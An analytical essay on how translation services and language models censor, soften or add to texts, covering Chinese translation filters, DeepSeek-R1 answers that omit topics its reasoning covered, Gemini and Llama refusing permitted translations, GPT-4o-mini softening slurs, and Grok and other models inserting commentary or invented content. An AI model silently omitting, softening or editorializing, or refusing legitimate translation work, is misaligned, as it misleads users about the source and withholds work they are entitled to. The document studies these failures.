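In an early case from November 2018, the software engineer Jane Manchun Wong noticed that the Android translation app from iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company, was dropping political terms. Reporters then tested the app for the South China Morning Post article *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms on its translation app*. When they said "Taiwan independence", the app returned only the Mandarin for "Taiwan". It translated "Tiananmen massacre" as the single character for "big". The iPhone version did not censor the three terms the reporters compared, so the Android version may have had a separate filter, although the two versions could also have used different models. A person close to the company said that no regulation required the blocking, but that iFlytek had to remove the words because many high-profile events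 used its services.

In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) looked for such behaviour systematically. The three worked at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They tested five services available in China: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. They inferred the censorship rules by running test material through each service and recording what triggered an omission. A rule here is a word, or a combination of words, that triggers censorship.

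All five services censored text. Lantern, an online corpus of findings extracted from research papers, lists 11,634 rules in total, and Youdao alone returned 9,414 from the general test set. These counts are a poor guide to which service censored most. Some of Youdao's "rules" were strings that no person would put on a list, such as one character repeated six times, and Ruo and colleagues suspected that Youdao was using a machine-learning classifier as well as keywords. A classifier has no fixed list to count, so the number of rules found probably depends on how much text the testers try.

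The services also differed in which text they checked. Alibaba and Bing checked only the user's input. Baidu and Tencent applied one set of rules to both input and output, and Youdao used a different set for each. This matters because most of the rules were in Chinese. An English article about Tiananmen might get past a filter that checks only the English input, but a filter that also checks the Chinese translation could catch it.

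The services left out a line, a sentence or the whole output, depending on the service and the rule. Bing was the harshest. Chiu (2024), in *Microsoft Bing’s censorship in China is even “more extreme” than Chinese companies’*, reported that mentioning President Xi Jinping was enough to stop Bing from returning any translation. Knockel told Rest of World, which published the article, that if two sentences in a five-paragraph text mentioned Xi, Bing's competitors would delete those two and translate the rest. That seems to understate Tencent's censorship. According to Lantern, 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including nicknames and romanised spellings, also made Tencent drop its entire output.

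Of the five services, only Alibaba gave users any sign that it had done something other than translate. It displayed the notice "Query csi check not pass", which few users would understand.

These omissions fit the definition of editorializing more clearly than most of what a language model does. The preference is visible in the rules themselves, whereas in the invented case of the twelve softened insults, it could be seen only by counting the model's slips. Of 286 rules that Ruo and colleagues drew at random, one concerned erotic content, while the vast majority targeted dissidents, Communist Party leaders, Tiananmen, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong or criticism of the government. However, the preference is more about topics than sides, since a filter that reacts to Xi's name would block a flattering profile of him as well as a hostile one.

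The findings describe the services at the time of the 2024 study, and their behaviour changes over time. In 2018, the South China Morning Post found no restriction on translating "Taiwan independence" or "Tiananmen June 4" in Baidu's app. Even within the study, Tencent enforced 4–5% of its rules inconsistently, perhaps because its servers held different lists. One complete translation therefore doesn't prove that a service has no rule against the text.

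The closest later measurement is in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), which studied chatbots. In March 2025, the researchers asked Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen 80 potentially sensitive questions in English and in both Chinese scripts, five times each. They intercepted the traffic between the server and their browser to compare what the service sent with what the user saw. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi, and the browser then replaced it with a content warning. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent the full answer to the user's computer, but only a word or two appeared on the screen.

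All five chatbots filtered both input and output. The input filters were very consistent, but of the 349 queries that triggered an output filter, only 29 did so in all five runs, because the model's wording changed each time. The same filters would presumably apply to translation requests, although Ablove and colleagues did not test that.

### A blank and a missing sentence

Knockel called Bing's blank output "more extreme" than deleting single sentences, and as censorship it is. As deception it is milder. Take an invented news item of three sentences: "The mayor opened the new bridge on Friday. Three workers died while building it. Families left flowers at the gate." Bing's approach would withhold all of it. Deleting only the second sentence produces this:

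> The mayor opened the new bridge on Friday. Families left flowers at the gate.

Both remaining sentences are accurate translations, but the flowers now look like congratulations. The reader has a false belief about what the reporter wrote, and probably about the bridge too. Nothing in the text suggests that anything was left out.

A user who gets an empty box at least knows that they haven't read the article. They may blame the connection when the cause is censorship, but that mistake isn't about what the article says.

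The iFlytek app produced both kinds of result for the same phrase. A typed query for "Taiwanese independence" in Mandarin returned an asterisk, while the English query returned "Taiwan". The asterisk is clearly not a translation, but "Taiwan" looks like one, so a user may not notice that "independence" was left out.

A blank is still not the better service, since someone who urgently needs the other four paragraphs of a letter loses them all over one sentence. A translation with a visible gap would give them those paragraphs without making them believe the translation is complete. A company that can delete a sentence automatically could presumably insert a marker just as easily.

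### Cuts in translated books

Publishers in China were removing passages from foreign books long before software did. They often make the cuts themselves for fear of punishment, and because the rules are vague, they tend to cut more than a censor might demand. Many authors learned only well after publication that the Chinese edition was incomplete. Comparing a whole book with its translation by hand is expensive, so few people do it. *Where Have All the Paragraphs Gone?* (Streisand, Wustrow and Houmansadr, 2023) describes a program built to do most of the comparison.

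The program first uses Google's translation software to turn the Chinese edition back into English. It splits both English texts into paragraphs and converts each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scores every possible pair of paragraphs, one from each text, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is close to 1 when two paragraphs mean nearly the same thing. The program looks for the one-to-one pairing of paragraphs with the highest total similarity, ignoring any pair that scores below a threshold. It then matches sentences the same way within each pair of paragraphs. It flags a sentence with no match as possibly cut, and one with a weak match as possibly altered. A person then checks the flagged passages.

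The check is necessary because translators split sentences. If a translator divides "wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age" into two, the program matches one half and reports the other as missing. Streisand and colleagues suggest joining a sentence reported as missing to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity score rises. The method also seems better at detecting deletions than softened wording, since one milder word in a long sentence would barely change the score.

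In the one chapter compared, the Chinese edition of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction* lacked 5 paragraphs and 31 sentences. The sentence count includes those in the missing paragraphs and counts a sentence more than once if it touched several topics. Fourteen of the sentences concerned Gao Xingjian, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2000. Others dealt with the Cultural Revolution, the Tiananmen massacre, Mao, the Great Leap Forward and the trade in blood plasma in Henan province, and one was about book censorship. The comparison turned up only one altered word, so whoever prepared this chapter almost always deleted passages instead of rewriting them.

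Streisand and colleagues gave ChatGPT a passage about Gao with its Chinese version and asked whether anything was missing. ChatGPT found the gap and suggested two explanations, censorship and a wish for concision. Concision is hard to believe as the main reason, given the topics that were cut. But the case study doesn't include a count of harmless cuts elsewhere in the chapter, which would show how freely the translator trimmed in general. A single chapter also can't show how common cuts like the one in the Gao passage are.

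### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

When a keyword filter removes a passage or someone cuts one from a book, the passage still exists in the data the server sent or in the source text. When the omission comes from a model's own habits, there is less to compare. Reasoning models give users one place to look, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some developers let users read it.

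Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, audited DeepSeek-R1 in February and March 2025 by comparing its reasoning with its answers. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese authorities have suppressed, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one. They added 20 topics unrelated to China as controls, such as the 2021 Suez Canal blockage. They then counted how many of each topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and how many of those also appeared in the answer.

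Twelve topics produced hard censorship, with four returning the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning contained at least one of the keywords but the answer contained none. Neither happened with any of the 20 comparison topics. Legal institutions, politics and historical events had the highest rates, while environmental and technological topics had none.

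Keyword matching can misjudge answers. One that used a synonym would score zero, while one that named the topic but left out every criticism of the government could pass. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "government" and "transparency" appeared in many of V3's replies but not in R1's matching answers, and the researchers interpreted this as suppression. But the words missing most often included "review", "dimension" and "objective", which sound like feedback on an essay, so V3 may have been commenting on the reasoning it received. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the 72 answers without keywords.

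The audit tested question answering, not translation. R1 had no source text to reproduce, and anyone who comments on a topic has to choose what to mention. But the audit's evidence about ability is still relevant to translation. In those 72 cases, the model had just written about the topic, so ignorance doesn't explain why the answer avoided it. Similarly, a model might leave a sentence out of a translation even though it understood the sentence. The audit doesn't establish whether training or a filter caused the gap, although the explicit error messages point to a filter in those four cases.

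It also doesn't estimate how often R1 would omit something from a translation, and the rate could be higher or lower than 11%. Having the sensitive words in the source text may make the model more likely to carry them over, but it also exposes them to any filter that searches the input. A good test would be to ask the model to translate the suppressed articles behind the 646 topics into English and then to check the results sentence by sentence, much as Streisand and colleagues did with Knight's chapter.

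## Insults, obscenity and hate made milder

A translation can keep every sentence of the source and still soften it. For example, an invented French complaint about a village vote reads *Ces culs-terreux ont encore voté contre l'école*. The noun *cul-terreux*, roughly "dirt-arse", is a slur for country people.

| Strength | English |
|---|---|
| Slur | Those hicks have voted against the school again. |
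| Insult | Those idiots have voted against the school again. |
| Mild criticism | Those short-sighted people have voted against the school again. |
| No criticism | The villagers have voted against the school again. |

All four sentences report the same vote. "Idiots" is also an insult, but replacing "hicks" with it may lose the most important information. "Hicks" is a slur that expresses contempt for country people in general, while "idiots" insults only these voters. A reader trying to work out whether the writer is a bigot or just angry needs to know which word the writer used.

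### Google Translate, Gemini and human subtitlers

*Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, presented at a symposium in Tilburg in July 2026, compared how Google Translate, a dedicated translation system, and Gemini, Google's language model, handled hate speech when translating a selection of English film and television subtitles into Italian. It tested Gemini 1.5, 2 and 3, and Google Translate in 2025 and 2026. Gemini received a generic request, with no attempt to get around its safeguards.

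Google Translate rendered the hate speech without softening it. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised it, and the latest version refused to translate it. The study attributes the refusals to Gemini's built-in ethical filters. Because the study is qualitative, it doesn't show how often Gemini responded in these ways.

Google Translate was the most useful of these systems for someone who wants to know what the characters said. The newer versions of Gemini were less helpful than the early ones but also less misleading, because a reader can see when a model has refused.

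Dedicated translation systems can also soften obscenity. *Netflix versus Google Translate* (Al-Darabee, Farghal and Haider, 2025) examined Arabic translations of 110 scatological expressions from *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Google Translate toned down 100 of them, while Netflix's subtitles toned down 64 and omitted another 16. Google Translate may have learned to do this from human subtitlers. *Netflix No-Censorship Policy in Subtitling Taboo Language from English into Arabic* (Alsharhan, 2020) found that subtitles replaced nearly half of the taboo language with euphemisms, despite Netflix's policy against censoring it.

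Language models do not always soften offensive language more than people do. In *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations*, which covers two films, ChatGPT most often replaced a taboo expression with another taboo expression, while the Disney+ subtitles most often deleted it. The article treats ChatGPT's directness as a weakness in handling culture-bound language, though a court interpreter would consider it proper translation.

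### How far GPT-4o-mini lowered the tone

The most careful measurement of softening comes from an experiment on paraphrase within English, not translation. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 expressions from slang and other dictionaries, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms. They found 23,347 web sentences containing these expressions and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone.

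Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then classified a sample of 1,250 originals, each with one paraphrase, without knowing which was which. They used four classes, numbered from least to most sensitive: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). Derogatory sentences insult or demean someone, and taboo ones are profane or obscene. For originals in class c, the size of the shift is:

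Δ(c) = average of (class of the paraphrase − c)

A negative number means that the paraphrases were milder.

| Class of the original | Average shift | Paraphrases that stayed in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | +0.16 | 87.1% |
| Informal (2) | −0.38 | 51.8% |
| Derogatory (3) | −0.87 | 37.9% |
| Taboo (4) | −1.7 | 15.6% |

About half of the taboo sentences became just informal. One original addressed someone with a homophobic slur and asked a crudely worded question about HIV. All three paraphrases removed the slur, and two replaced it with "individual". Only one kept the question's crude wording.

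GPT-4o-mini refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, about one in 300. Someone who counted only refusals would conclude that the model had little trouble with offensive text.

Part of the shift could come from the scale. Taboo is at the top and polite is at the bottom, so inconsistent judgements would push sentences at both ends towards the middle. But the polite sentences moved by only 0.16, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain most of a drop of 1.7. The scale also mixes obscenity with insult, so a sentence that loses its obscenity but keeps its insult falls from taboo to derogatory.

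The experiment's implications for translation are less clear. A model might soften less when it translates, because it has a particular word to match, whereas a request to paraphrase invites new wording. It might also soften more if its vocabulary of insults is smaller in the target language. Ferrara and colleagues tested only one model, a July 2024 version, on sentences from a single web corpus.

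### What translation studies have counted

Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden have since described the same habit in translation in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025). They studied four collections of social media and forum posts with human translations. The convention in all four was to match open profanity with equivalent profanity. Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B tended to choose softer words unless told otherwise. It turned *un réveil casse couille*, a "ball-breaking" wake-up, into "a rough awakening". When the researchers added the collection's translation guidelines to the request, it wrote "a shitty wake-up".

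Another of their examples shows why counting swear words isn't enough. An English football fan's post began "dont fuck with Merica". The human translator used *leg dich nicht mit Merica an*, a German idiom meaning "don't pick a fight with America", which keeps the warning without a swear word. Gemma's first version was *Störe Amerika nicht*, or "don't disturb America", which turns the warning into a request for quiet. When given the guidelines, it translated the phrase word for word, using the German equivalent of "fuck". Nishimwe and colleagues also found that instructions to keep profanity sometimes made Gemma add swear words that weren't in the original.

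Instructions to preserve offensiveness don't always work. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the offensiveness of posts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English. They gave GPT-4o mini human-checked examples of suitably harsh translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The Tamil translations still averaged only 2.49 out of 5 for conveying meaning and tone, against 3.30 for the human-approved examples, and annotators complained of softened insults and polite substitutes. The model may not be the only cause, because Singlish slang often has no direct Tamil equivalent and only two people rated the Tamil. The human volunteers who helped to prepare the examples also tended to clean up their own translations.

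Neither study gives a rate of softening, and both used models that are now old. Researchers have counted refusals instead. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 3% of requests in Nishimwe and colleagues' collections, and up to 8% when they added guidelines that included preserving profanity, so asking for a more faithful translation made this model more likely to refuse. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a safety filter blocked only 10 of 17,495 translations from African American English into standard American English. These figures vary with the model and the text, and Ferrara's experiment suggests that a low refusal rate is weak evidence of how much a model softens. Bilingual raters could get a usable rate of softening by applying the same four classes to source texts and their translations.

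The problem may also extend beyond abuse, since GDELT, a project that monitors the world's news, has reported shifts of tone in translation too.

### Guarding against toxicity the source lacked

Earlier research on large translation systems was mainly about the opposite error, in which a translation adds toxicity. In 2022, Meta's No Language Left Behind project (NLLB) released models for translating between 200 languages and compiled lists of toxic words in each language, including profanities, common insults and hate speech terms. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used these lists to look for added toxicity, which they defined as toxicity that appears in a translation but not in its source. They deliberately excluded toxicity that a translation deletes.

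In one study, an NLLB model translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences were built by putting hundreds of different descriptions of people into templates, giving sentences such as "I am a disabled parent". Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of the translations contained a word from a list of toxic words. For example, the Catalan translation of "Hi! I'm a gangly child" used the word *malparit*, or bastard, for the child. This is a serious error, especially for a speaker who can't read Catalan. But none of the English sentences contained a listed word, so the study couldn't show whether the model softens such words.

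One early remedy was to remove sentence pairs from the training data if only one side contained a toxic word. This filter discards pairs in which the human translator added an insult and pairs in which the translator removed one, so in principle it should discourage softening too. However, applying it means retraining the whole system.

Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, proposed a cheaper method called MinTox:

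1. The system translates the sentence normally, and a detector checks the translation for listed words.
2. If it finds one, it checks the source text as well.
3. If the source is toxic too, the translation stands.
4. If the source is clean, the system translates again and discards any candidate containing the offending word.

On the template sentences, MinTox reduced the share of text translations with added toxicity from 0.41% to 0.03%. Some corrections were good. The first Spanish translation of "I'm a stocky girl" meant "I'm a stupid girl", and the second used the right adjective. But when a word is banned, the system may replace it with another wrong one. In Spanish, a "redneck mother" went from "stupid" to "dishonest", and in a Russian translation of "I'm not a mute girl", "dumb" became "deaf".

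MinTox dropped the adjective from the Catalan translation of "I think swole women are the worst", leaving "I think women are the worst". The new sentence is more hateful than the original because it disparages all women rather than just muscular ones, though none of its words is on a toxicity list. Costa-jussà and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate successes and failures, so they don't show how common such damage is. The translations were also wrong before MinTox changed them, so it usually replaced one error with another.

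Neither team wanted to clean up texts that were already toxic. The 2022 paper describes its goal as keeping translations faithful to their inputs, and acknowledges that other people could use its word lists to suppress any toxicity. MinTox leaves toxic sources alone for the same reason. But the researchers measured only added toxicity, and this limitation has persisted. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation models for 1,600 languages, reports that fewer than 1.5% of translations triggered its flag for added toxicity, and infers that the models reliably preserve the toxicity of source texts. Because the flag responds only to increases, a model that replaced every slur with a polite word could also pass.

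### When milder wording is justified

Translators sometimes have good reasons to soften a text. A teacher may want a class to read a foreign politician's speech without the slurs, and someone who has suffered racist abuse may not want to see more of it. Television companies have to follow broadcasting rules about language, even when that makes their subtitles less faithful. In each case someone has asked for milder wording or knows to expect it, so the softening is a licensed change.

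*Can the English–Arabic subtitles of stand-up comedies on Netflix be ethically evaluated?* (2026) argues that no single verdict on such subtitles is possible. A euphemism that lets an Arabic-speaking audience enjoy the joke may be acceptable when judged by its consequences but wrong when judged by duties to the source. This argument seems right for comedy, where viewers mostly want to laugh, but it is much less persuasive when someone pastes a message into a chatbot to find out what another person wrote to them.

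Content moderators often need translations that keep the force of the original. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested systems that translate a post into English and then use an English classifier to judge whether it is toxic. For 13 of 16 languages, the best of these systems beat the best available classifier that read the original but hadn't been trained on similar data. When Llama 3.1 8B did the translating, it refused to translate some of the posts the classifier needed to judge. After further training on translation data, it translated every refused post that human annotators checked. A company can count refusals, but if the model softens a post instead, the classifier can miss the abuse, which may then stay online.

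A milder translation can affect a verdict. Suppose a witness receives a text that means "I'll cut your throat if you testify", and a model translates it as "You'll regret it if you testify". Both are threats, but only the original threatens to kill. The witness may decide not to call the police, and an officer who relies on the same translation may treat the threat as less urgent.

Softening can also make a harmless remark look alarming. In an example from Nishimwe and colleagues, a fan jokes about not having killed themselves after a boring game, and a censoring translator might change "killed" to "harmed". The milder word loses the exaggeration that signalled a joke, so the remark sounds more like something the fan might mean.

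Most reasons for softening a translation don't require hiding the change. The teacher's class can know that the speech contained slurs, and a reader who finds slurs upsetting can be told that one was there without seeing it. But the witness and the moderator are harmed mainly because they don't know that anything has changed. So a model that is unsure who is asking has little reason to soften silently, even though post-training may have rewarded gentle wording in conversation.

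## Explanations, comments and claims added

A model can add to any text, whereas it can soften only what is harsh. For example, a Danish newspaper might print *Ministeren kaldte aftalen en sejr*, or "The minister called the agreement a victory," in a story about fishing quotas. A translator who writes "the fisheries agreement" is adding a clarification for someone who reads the line on its own. Adding "although most economists disagree" inserts a comment. Adding "and promised to resign if it failed" inserts an invention, because nothing in the Danish is about resigning.

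Each version attributes to the newspaper something it didn't print. Marking the addition fixes the first two, since the translator can write "the [fisheries] agreement" and mention the economists in a note. Marking wouldn't fix the promise to resign, which would be just as false in a note.

### Four kinds of overgeneration

Before language models, research on invented content in machine translation mostly concerned failures of dedicated translation systems, which researchers called hallucinations. A system might repeat one word over and over, or produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. One of the better warning signs was the probability the system assigned to its output, which tended to be low when it was hallucinating.

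*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes other ways language models fail. Vasileva and Sim work for Language Weaver, the machine translation business of the translation company RWS. They noticed the additions when the company's quality-checking software rated some translations "good" that people had rated only "adequate". The software was missing additions because they were fluent and fitted the subject. They call any output without a basis in the source an overgeneration, whether or not it does harm, and sort overgenerations into four kinds.

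| Kind | What the output looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | The same word or symbol, repeated | Italian *aspetta* ("wait"), more than a hundred times |
| Detached | Fluent text, with little or nothing from the source | An apology for not translating a sentence that contains swearing |
| Partially detached | A translation plus a chunk of extra text | "Translation into Italian:" placed before the Italian |
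| Minimally detached | A mostly correct translation with a couple of plausible extra words | A country's name that the source doesn't contain |

In general, the more of an output that has no source in the original text, the less likely it is to mislead the reader. Nobody mistakes a page of *aspetta* for a translation. The model that apologized was responding to a complaint about Microsoft's OneDrive, and it offered to translate "a more polite version" instead, so the user knew that the complaint had not been translated. Models also refused because of threats and copyrighted material. Another model, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, explained that a fraction needs no translation. These outputs are a nuisance for a company that puts them directly into a document, but they don't deceive anyone who reads them.

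An English sentence described the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a grave threat to peace, and the Dutch translation replaced "its" with *van Noord-Korea* ("North Korea's"). Dutch has words for "its", so the language didn't force the change. If the previous sentence was about North Korea, the addition is accurate and some editors would welcome it. If it was about Iran, the translation attributes the program to the wrong country. Vasileva and Sim say only that the insertion could be politically insensitive in some contexts. That seems too mild, because a Dutch reader would believe that the author had named North Korea and would have no reason to check.

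### Finding the extra words

To catch additions this small, Vasileva and Sim built a detector called CheckAlign. Some earlier detectors looked inside the translation system, at how much each word of the output drew on the source. A company that checks finished translations doesn't have those internal measurements, so CheckAlign works from the two texts alone:

1. An alignment program links each word of the source to the words that express it in the translation.
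2. CheckAlign goes through the translation in order and picks out the words without any link.
3. If it finds an unbroken run of *n* or more such words, it flags the run as a probable addition. Vasileva and Sim tried different values, settled on two or three as suitable for small additions, and reported their results for two.

In the Danish example, CheckAlign should easily flag "and promised to resign if it failed" because the phrase has no counterpart in the source. It would not flag "fisheries" because that is a single word.

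They also took the company's quality-checking model, which had learned from about 850,000 rated sentence pairs, and trained it further on artificial overgenerations so that it would give such translations low scores. In the table, a translation counts as flagged if either detector flagged it.

| Test set | Segments | Overgenerations | Share of overgenerations found | Share of flags that were correct |
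|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations from a public competition | 4,901 | 54 | 100% | 81% |
| Problems seen by the company's developers | 955 | 239 | 75% | 36% |
| Output of an automatic editing system | 44 | 22 | 95% | 95% |
| A customer's trial | 92 | 71 | 100% | 96% |
| Artificial "Sure! Here is a translation" prefixes | 695 | 695 | 100% | Not informative |
| Small additions, English to Italian | 197 | 22 | 77% | 22% |
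| Hallucinations of older, dedicated systems | 380 | 380 | 68% | Not informative |

The last column is uninformative for two of the sets because every segment in them counts as an overgeneration, so no flag could be wrong. The score on the older systems' hallucinations is also hard to interpret. One target sentence about friendly and helpful staff appears 104 times in that set, and some of the supposed hallucinations are incomplete translations, such as "Brussels" for a German sentence meaning "Recorded in Brussels in June".

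The results are strong for additions a person would notice anyway, but much weaker for small ones. CheckAlign found 17 of the 22 small additions but also raised 59 false alarms, so a reviewer would have to read 76 flagged segments to find the 17. The quality model raised no false alarms on this set but found only four of the additions. Sentence-similarity scores, like those Streisand and colleagues used to find cuts in books, didn't work in early trials.

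Most of the false alarms had mundane causes. For example, Italian may need several words where English uses one, as when "kids get 56 pieces" becomes *i bambini avranno a disposizione 56 pezzi*, and the aligner fails to connect all of them to "get". Other cases are debatable. One translation rendered "we're keeping our fingers crossed" as "we keep our fingers crossed and hope", and Vasileva and Sim were unsure whether "and hope" counted as an addition.

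Only three of the 59 were strictly explicitation, which means spelling out what the source leaves implicit. Vasileva and Sim found clearer cases in the output of newer models. "A&E", a British abbreviation for a hospital's emergency department, became *pronto soccorso*, which Italians understand. "Al's was around the corner" became "Al's shop was around the corner". They praise the second change as what a good translator would do, and human translators approved it, so the context presumably supported a shop. But on its own, "Al's" could as easily be a bar or somebody's flat. As with North Korea, the model replaced something vague with something definite. Whether that helps or misleads depends on the rest of the document, which a detector that compares one sentence with its translation does not have.

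CheckAlign misses single added words because they fall below its threshold. If it flagged every unlinked word, it would flag many good translations, since articles and other small words often have no counterpart in the source. It therefore missed the added "breathtaking" in *una vista mozzafiato sul mare* ("a breathtaking view of the sea"). Vasileva and Sim explain all five misses this way, but one of their examples adds two words, *e luminoso* ("and bright"), to the description of a large screen. Perhaps the aligner linked the *e* to one of the two "ands" later in the English sentence, which would have left only one unlinked word.

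Adding "breathtaking" to a property listing is harmless, but adding a word such as "alleged" or "illegal" to a news report can determine whom the reader believes, and it would go unnoticed in the same way.

None of these sets shows how often models add material. The company assembled several of them from problems people had already reported. The 22 small additions come from segments on which translators had left comments, which Vasileva and Sim turned into error labels. Models produced those translations in 2023, so the proportion is weak evidence about current models. The company also sells translation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that it can detect such errors. It has released three of its five internal test sets, including the one with small additions, where its detectors did worst. The other two contain customers' data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that produced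 some of the best scores.

### Rebuttals in Russian government statements

The additions in Vasileva and Sim's examples are mostly helpful phrases, guesses and comments about the task. The GDELT Project, which machine-translates the news it monitors, has described models adding objections to the text. The project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* reports that language models frequently insert statements that clarify the original or give context, and rarely set them apart from the translation.

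The post's example is a Russian government statement that Russia will remain in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. A model might translate the sentence accurately and then add, in the same paragraph, that this is "a false statement being used to falsely justify" an unprovoked invasion. The post also describes models that rewrote Kremlin statements to praise the Ukrainian government and condemn Putin.

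The inserted sentence is true but, like the silently corrected factory figure, it misleads readers about the source. An analyst who searches the translations for changes in Russia's position would find an apparent admission by the Russian government that its justification for the war was false. GDELT complains that people and software would both flag such a speech at once and then waste a lot of time on it. A less suspicious reader might believe the admission.

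GDELT also objects to much smaller additions, such as "US President Biden" where the source has only "Biden", arguing that the title can make an attack on Biden look neutral or even respectful. This seems right for a hostile speech but overstated for an ordinary news report, where many newspapers would add the title for readers abroad who might not recognize the name. Translating "Bidenomics" as "President Biden's economic policies" is harder to defend, because it loses the mockery that the nickname often carries.

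The post is undated, but the posts around it place it in September 2023. In the list of posts by Kalev Leetaru, GDELT's founder, it comes shortly after GDELT Project's *35th MINDS Conference Toronto*, which announces a talk "next month". GDELT Project's *This Week* (2023) is dated 9 October, and a post next to it places the same conference in the previous week. The observations are therefore more than three years old and concern models that nobody would now choose for this work. The post doesn't name the models, but GDELT had just published experiments with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM.

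The post gives no rate, so "frequently" could mean one translation in five or one in five hundred. Its wording ("might state", "might translate") suggests that the Russian example is an illustration and not a recorded output. The GDELT Project did count refusals in at least one case. *More Experiments With LLM Translation* reports that PaLM returned nothing in 6 of 11 attempts to translate an ordinary Chinese news passage, apparently about an incident at a hairdresser's.

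A follow-up written the next day, GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, reports that models refused far more often when the news concerned Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues or discrimination, but again gives no figures. It also points out that refusals can mislead people who read a daily digest built from thousands of automatic translations. Unlike someone who pastes in an article and sees the refusal, they may see only the articles that were translated and conclude that the foreign press had little to report about discrimination.

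GDELT's account is good evidence that people who translated news in bulk encountered unmarked commentary in 2023. It doesn't show how common the problem was or whether it persists.

### Grok and Modi's greeting to the Maldives

A recorded case exists from January 2026. India celebrates Republic Day on 26 January, and the president of the Maldives, Mohamed Muizzu, had sent greetings. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, replied on the social network X in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. Grok, the language model that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and that X builds into its network, offered readers an English translation. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* printed both texts, and the main elements compare like this:

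| Modi's message, in English | Grok's output |
|---|---|
| Greetings on India's "77th Republic Day" | "India's 77th Independence Day celebrations were held in the Maldives" |
| The countries will keep working together for "the people of both countries" | The Maldivian government took part in the event and "in the anti-India campaigns of the people" |
| A wish for the prosperity and happiness of the Maldivian people | In "the two anti-India campaigns", the government was "at the forefront of the protests" |

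The rows pair the texts only by position because hardly anything in the output corresponds to the message. Most of Modi's followers can't read Dhivehi, and the output appeared under his name. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok AI Mistranslation of PM Modi's Maldives Post Sparks Online Row* describes a worry that people would take it for India's official position, although Modi was replying to a friendly greeting.

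Neither NDTV nor the news agency IANS, which reported the incident on 27 January, quotes any explanation from X or xAI, and neither company seems to have published one. IANS took Grok's wording from "a leading portal", so the two reports may be based on the same screenshot.

The first evidence for weak skill is in the output itself, which opens with the words "Sukuriyya, Raayithun Majlis". The first word looks like a garbled form of the Dhivehi for "thank you", and the other two resemble the name of the Maldivian parliament. Grok then refers to "this Sukuriya government", apparently mistaking "thank you" for the name of a government. A model that understood the message and was deliberately distorting it would be unlikely to make that mistake. "India", "77th", "people" and "two" all survive from the original in some form, as one would expect if Grok recognised scattered words and composed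 sentences around them.

Later reports of trouble with Dhivehi support the same conclusion. SunOnline's *X gai online khabaruthakuge surukheethah nubaikoh tharujamaavanee keevve?* (2026), published in October by the Maldivian news site Sun, discusses why X mistranslates online headlines. Grok's automatic translation, which X had introduced worldwide in April, was turning Dhivehi headlines into unrelated English, often under the label "translated from Estonian". Sun blames poor language detection, especially for Dhivehi written in Latin letters, and the shortage of digital text in the language. Some readers assumed that Sun's staff had written the nonsense and sent screenshots to the management, demanding action against the employees responsible.

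The comparison is imperfect. In January Grok evidently identified the post as having something to do with India and the Maldives, so it hadn't mistaken the text for Estonian. Lack of skill explains why Grok made something up, but not why it made up this particular content, since a model that only lacked skill could have invented a trade agreement or a cricket match instead.

Political association fills that gap. Relations between India and the Maldives had been bad in recent years, and much of the English-language news about the two countries concerned the quarrel. The Diplomat's *India-Maldives War of Words on Social Media Triggers Diplomatic Row* (2024) accuses Muizzu of fuelling anti-India sentiment and Modi of doing little to stop supporters from trolling critics. A model trained on many such articles may assign a high probability to "anti-India campaigns" after a mention of both countries.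 That would be a learned association and need not involve a preference for either side.

The output fits badly with a stronger political reading, that Grok was hostile to Modi. It contains an accusation against the Maldivian government that an Indian nationalist might make, and it embarrassed Modi only because it appeared as his words. Grok did have a reputation in India for hostility to Modi. Noor Hindi (2025), in *Pal*, a University of Michigan news item, reported that Grok had repeatedly criticised Modi's party and become a favourite among his critics.

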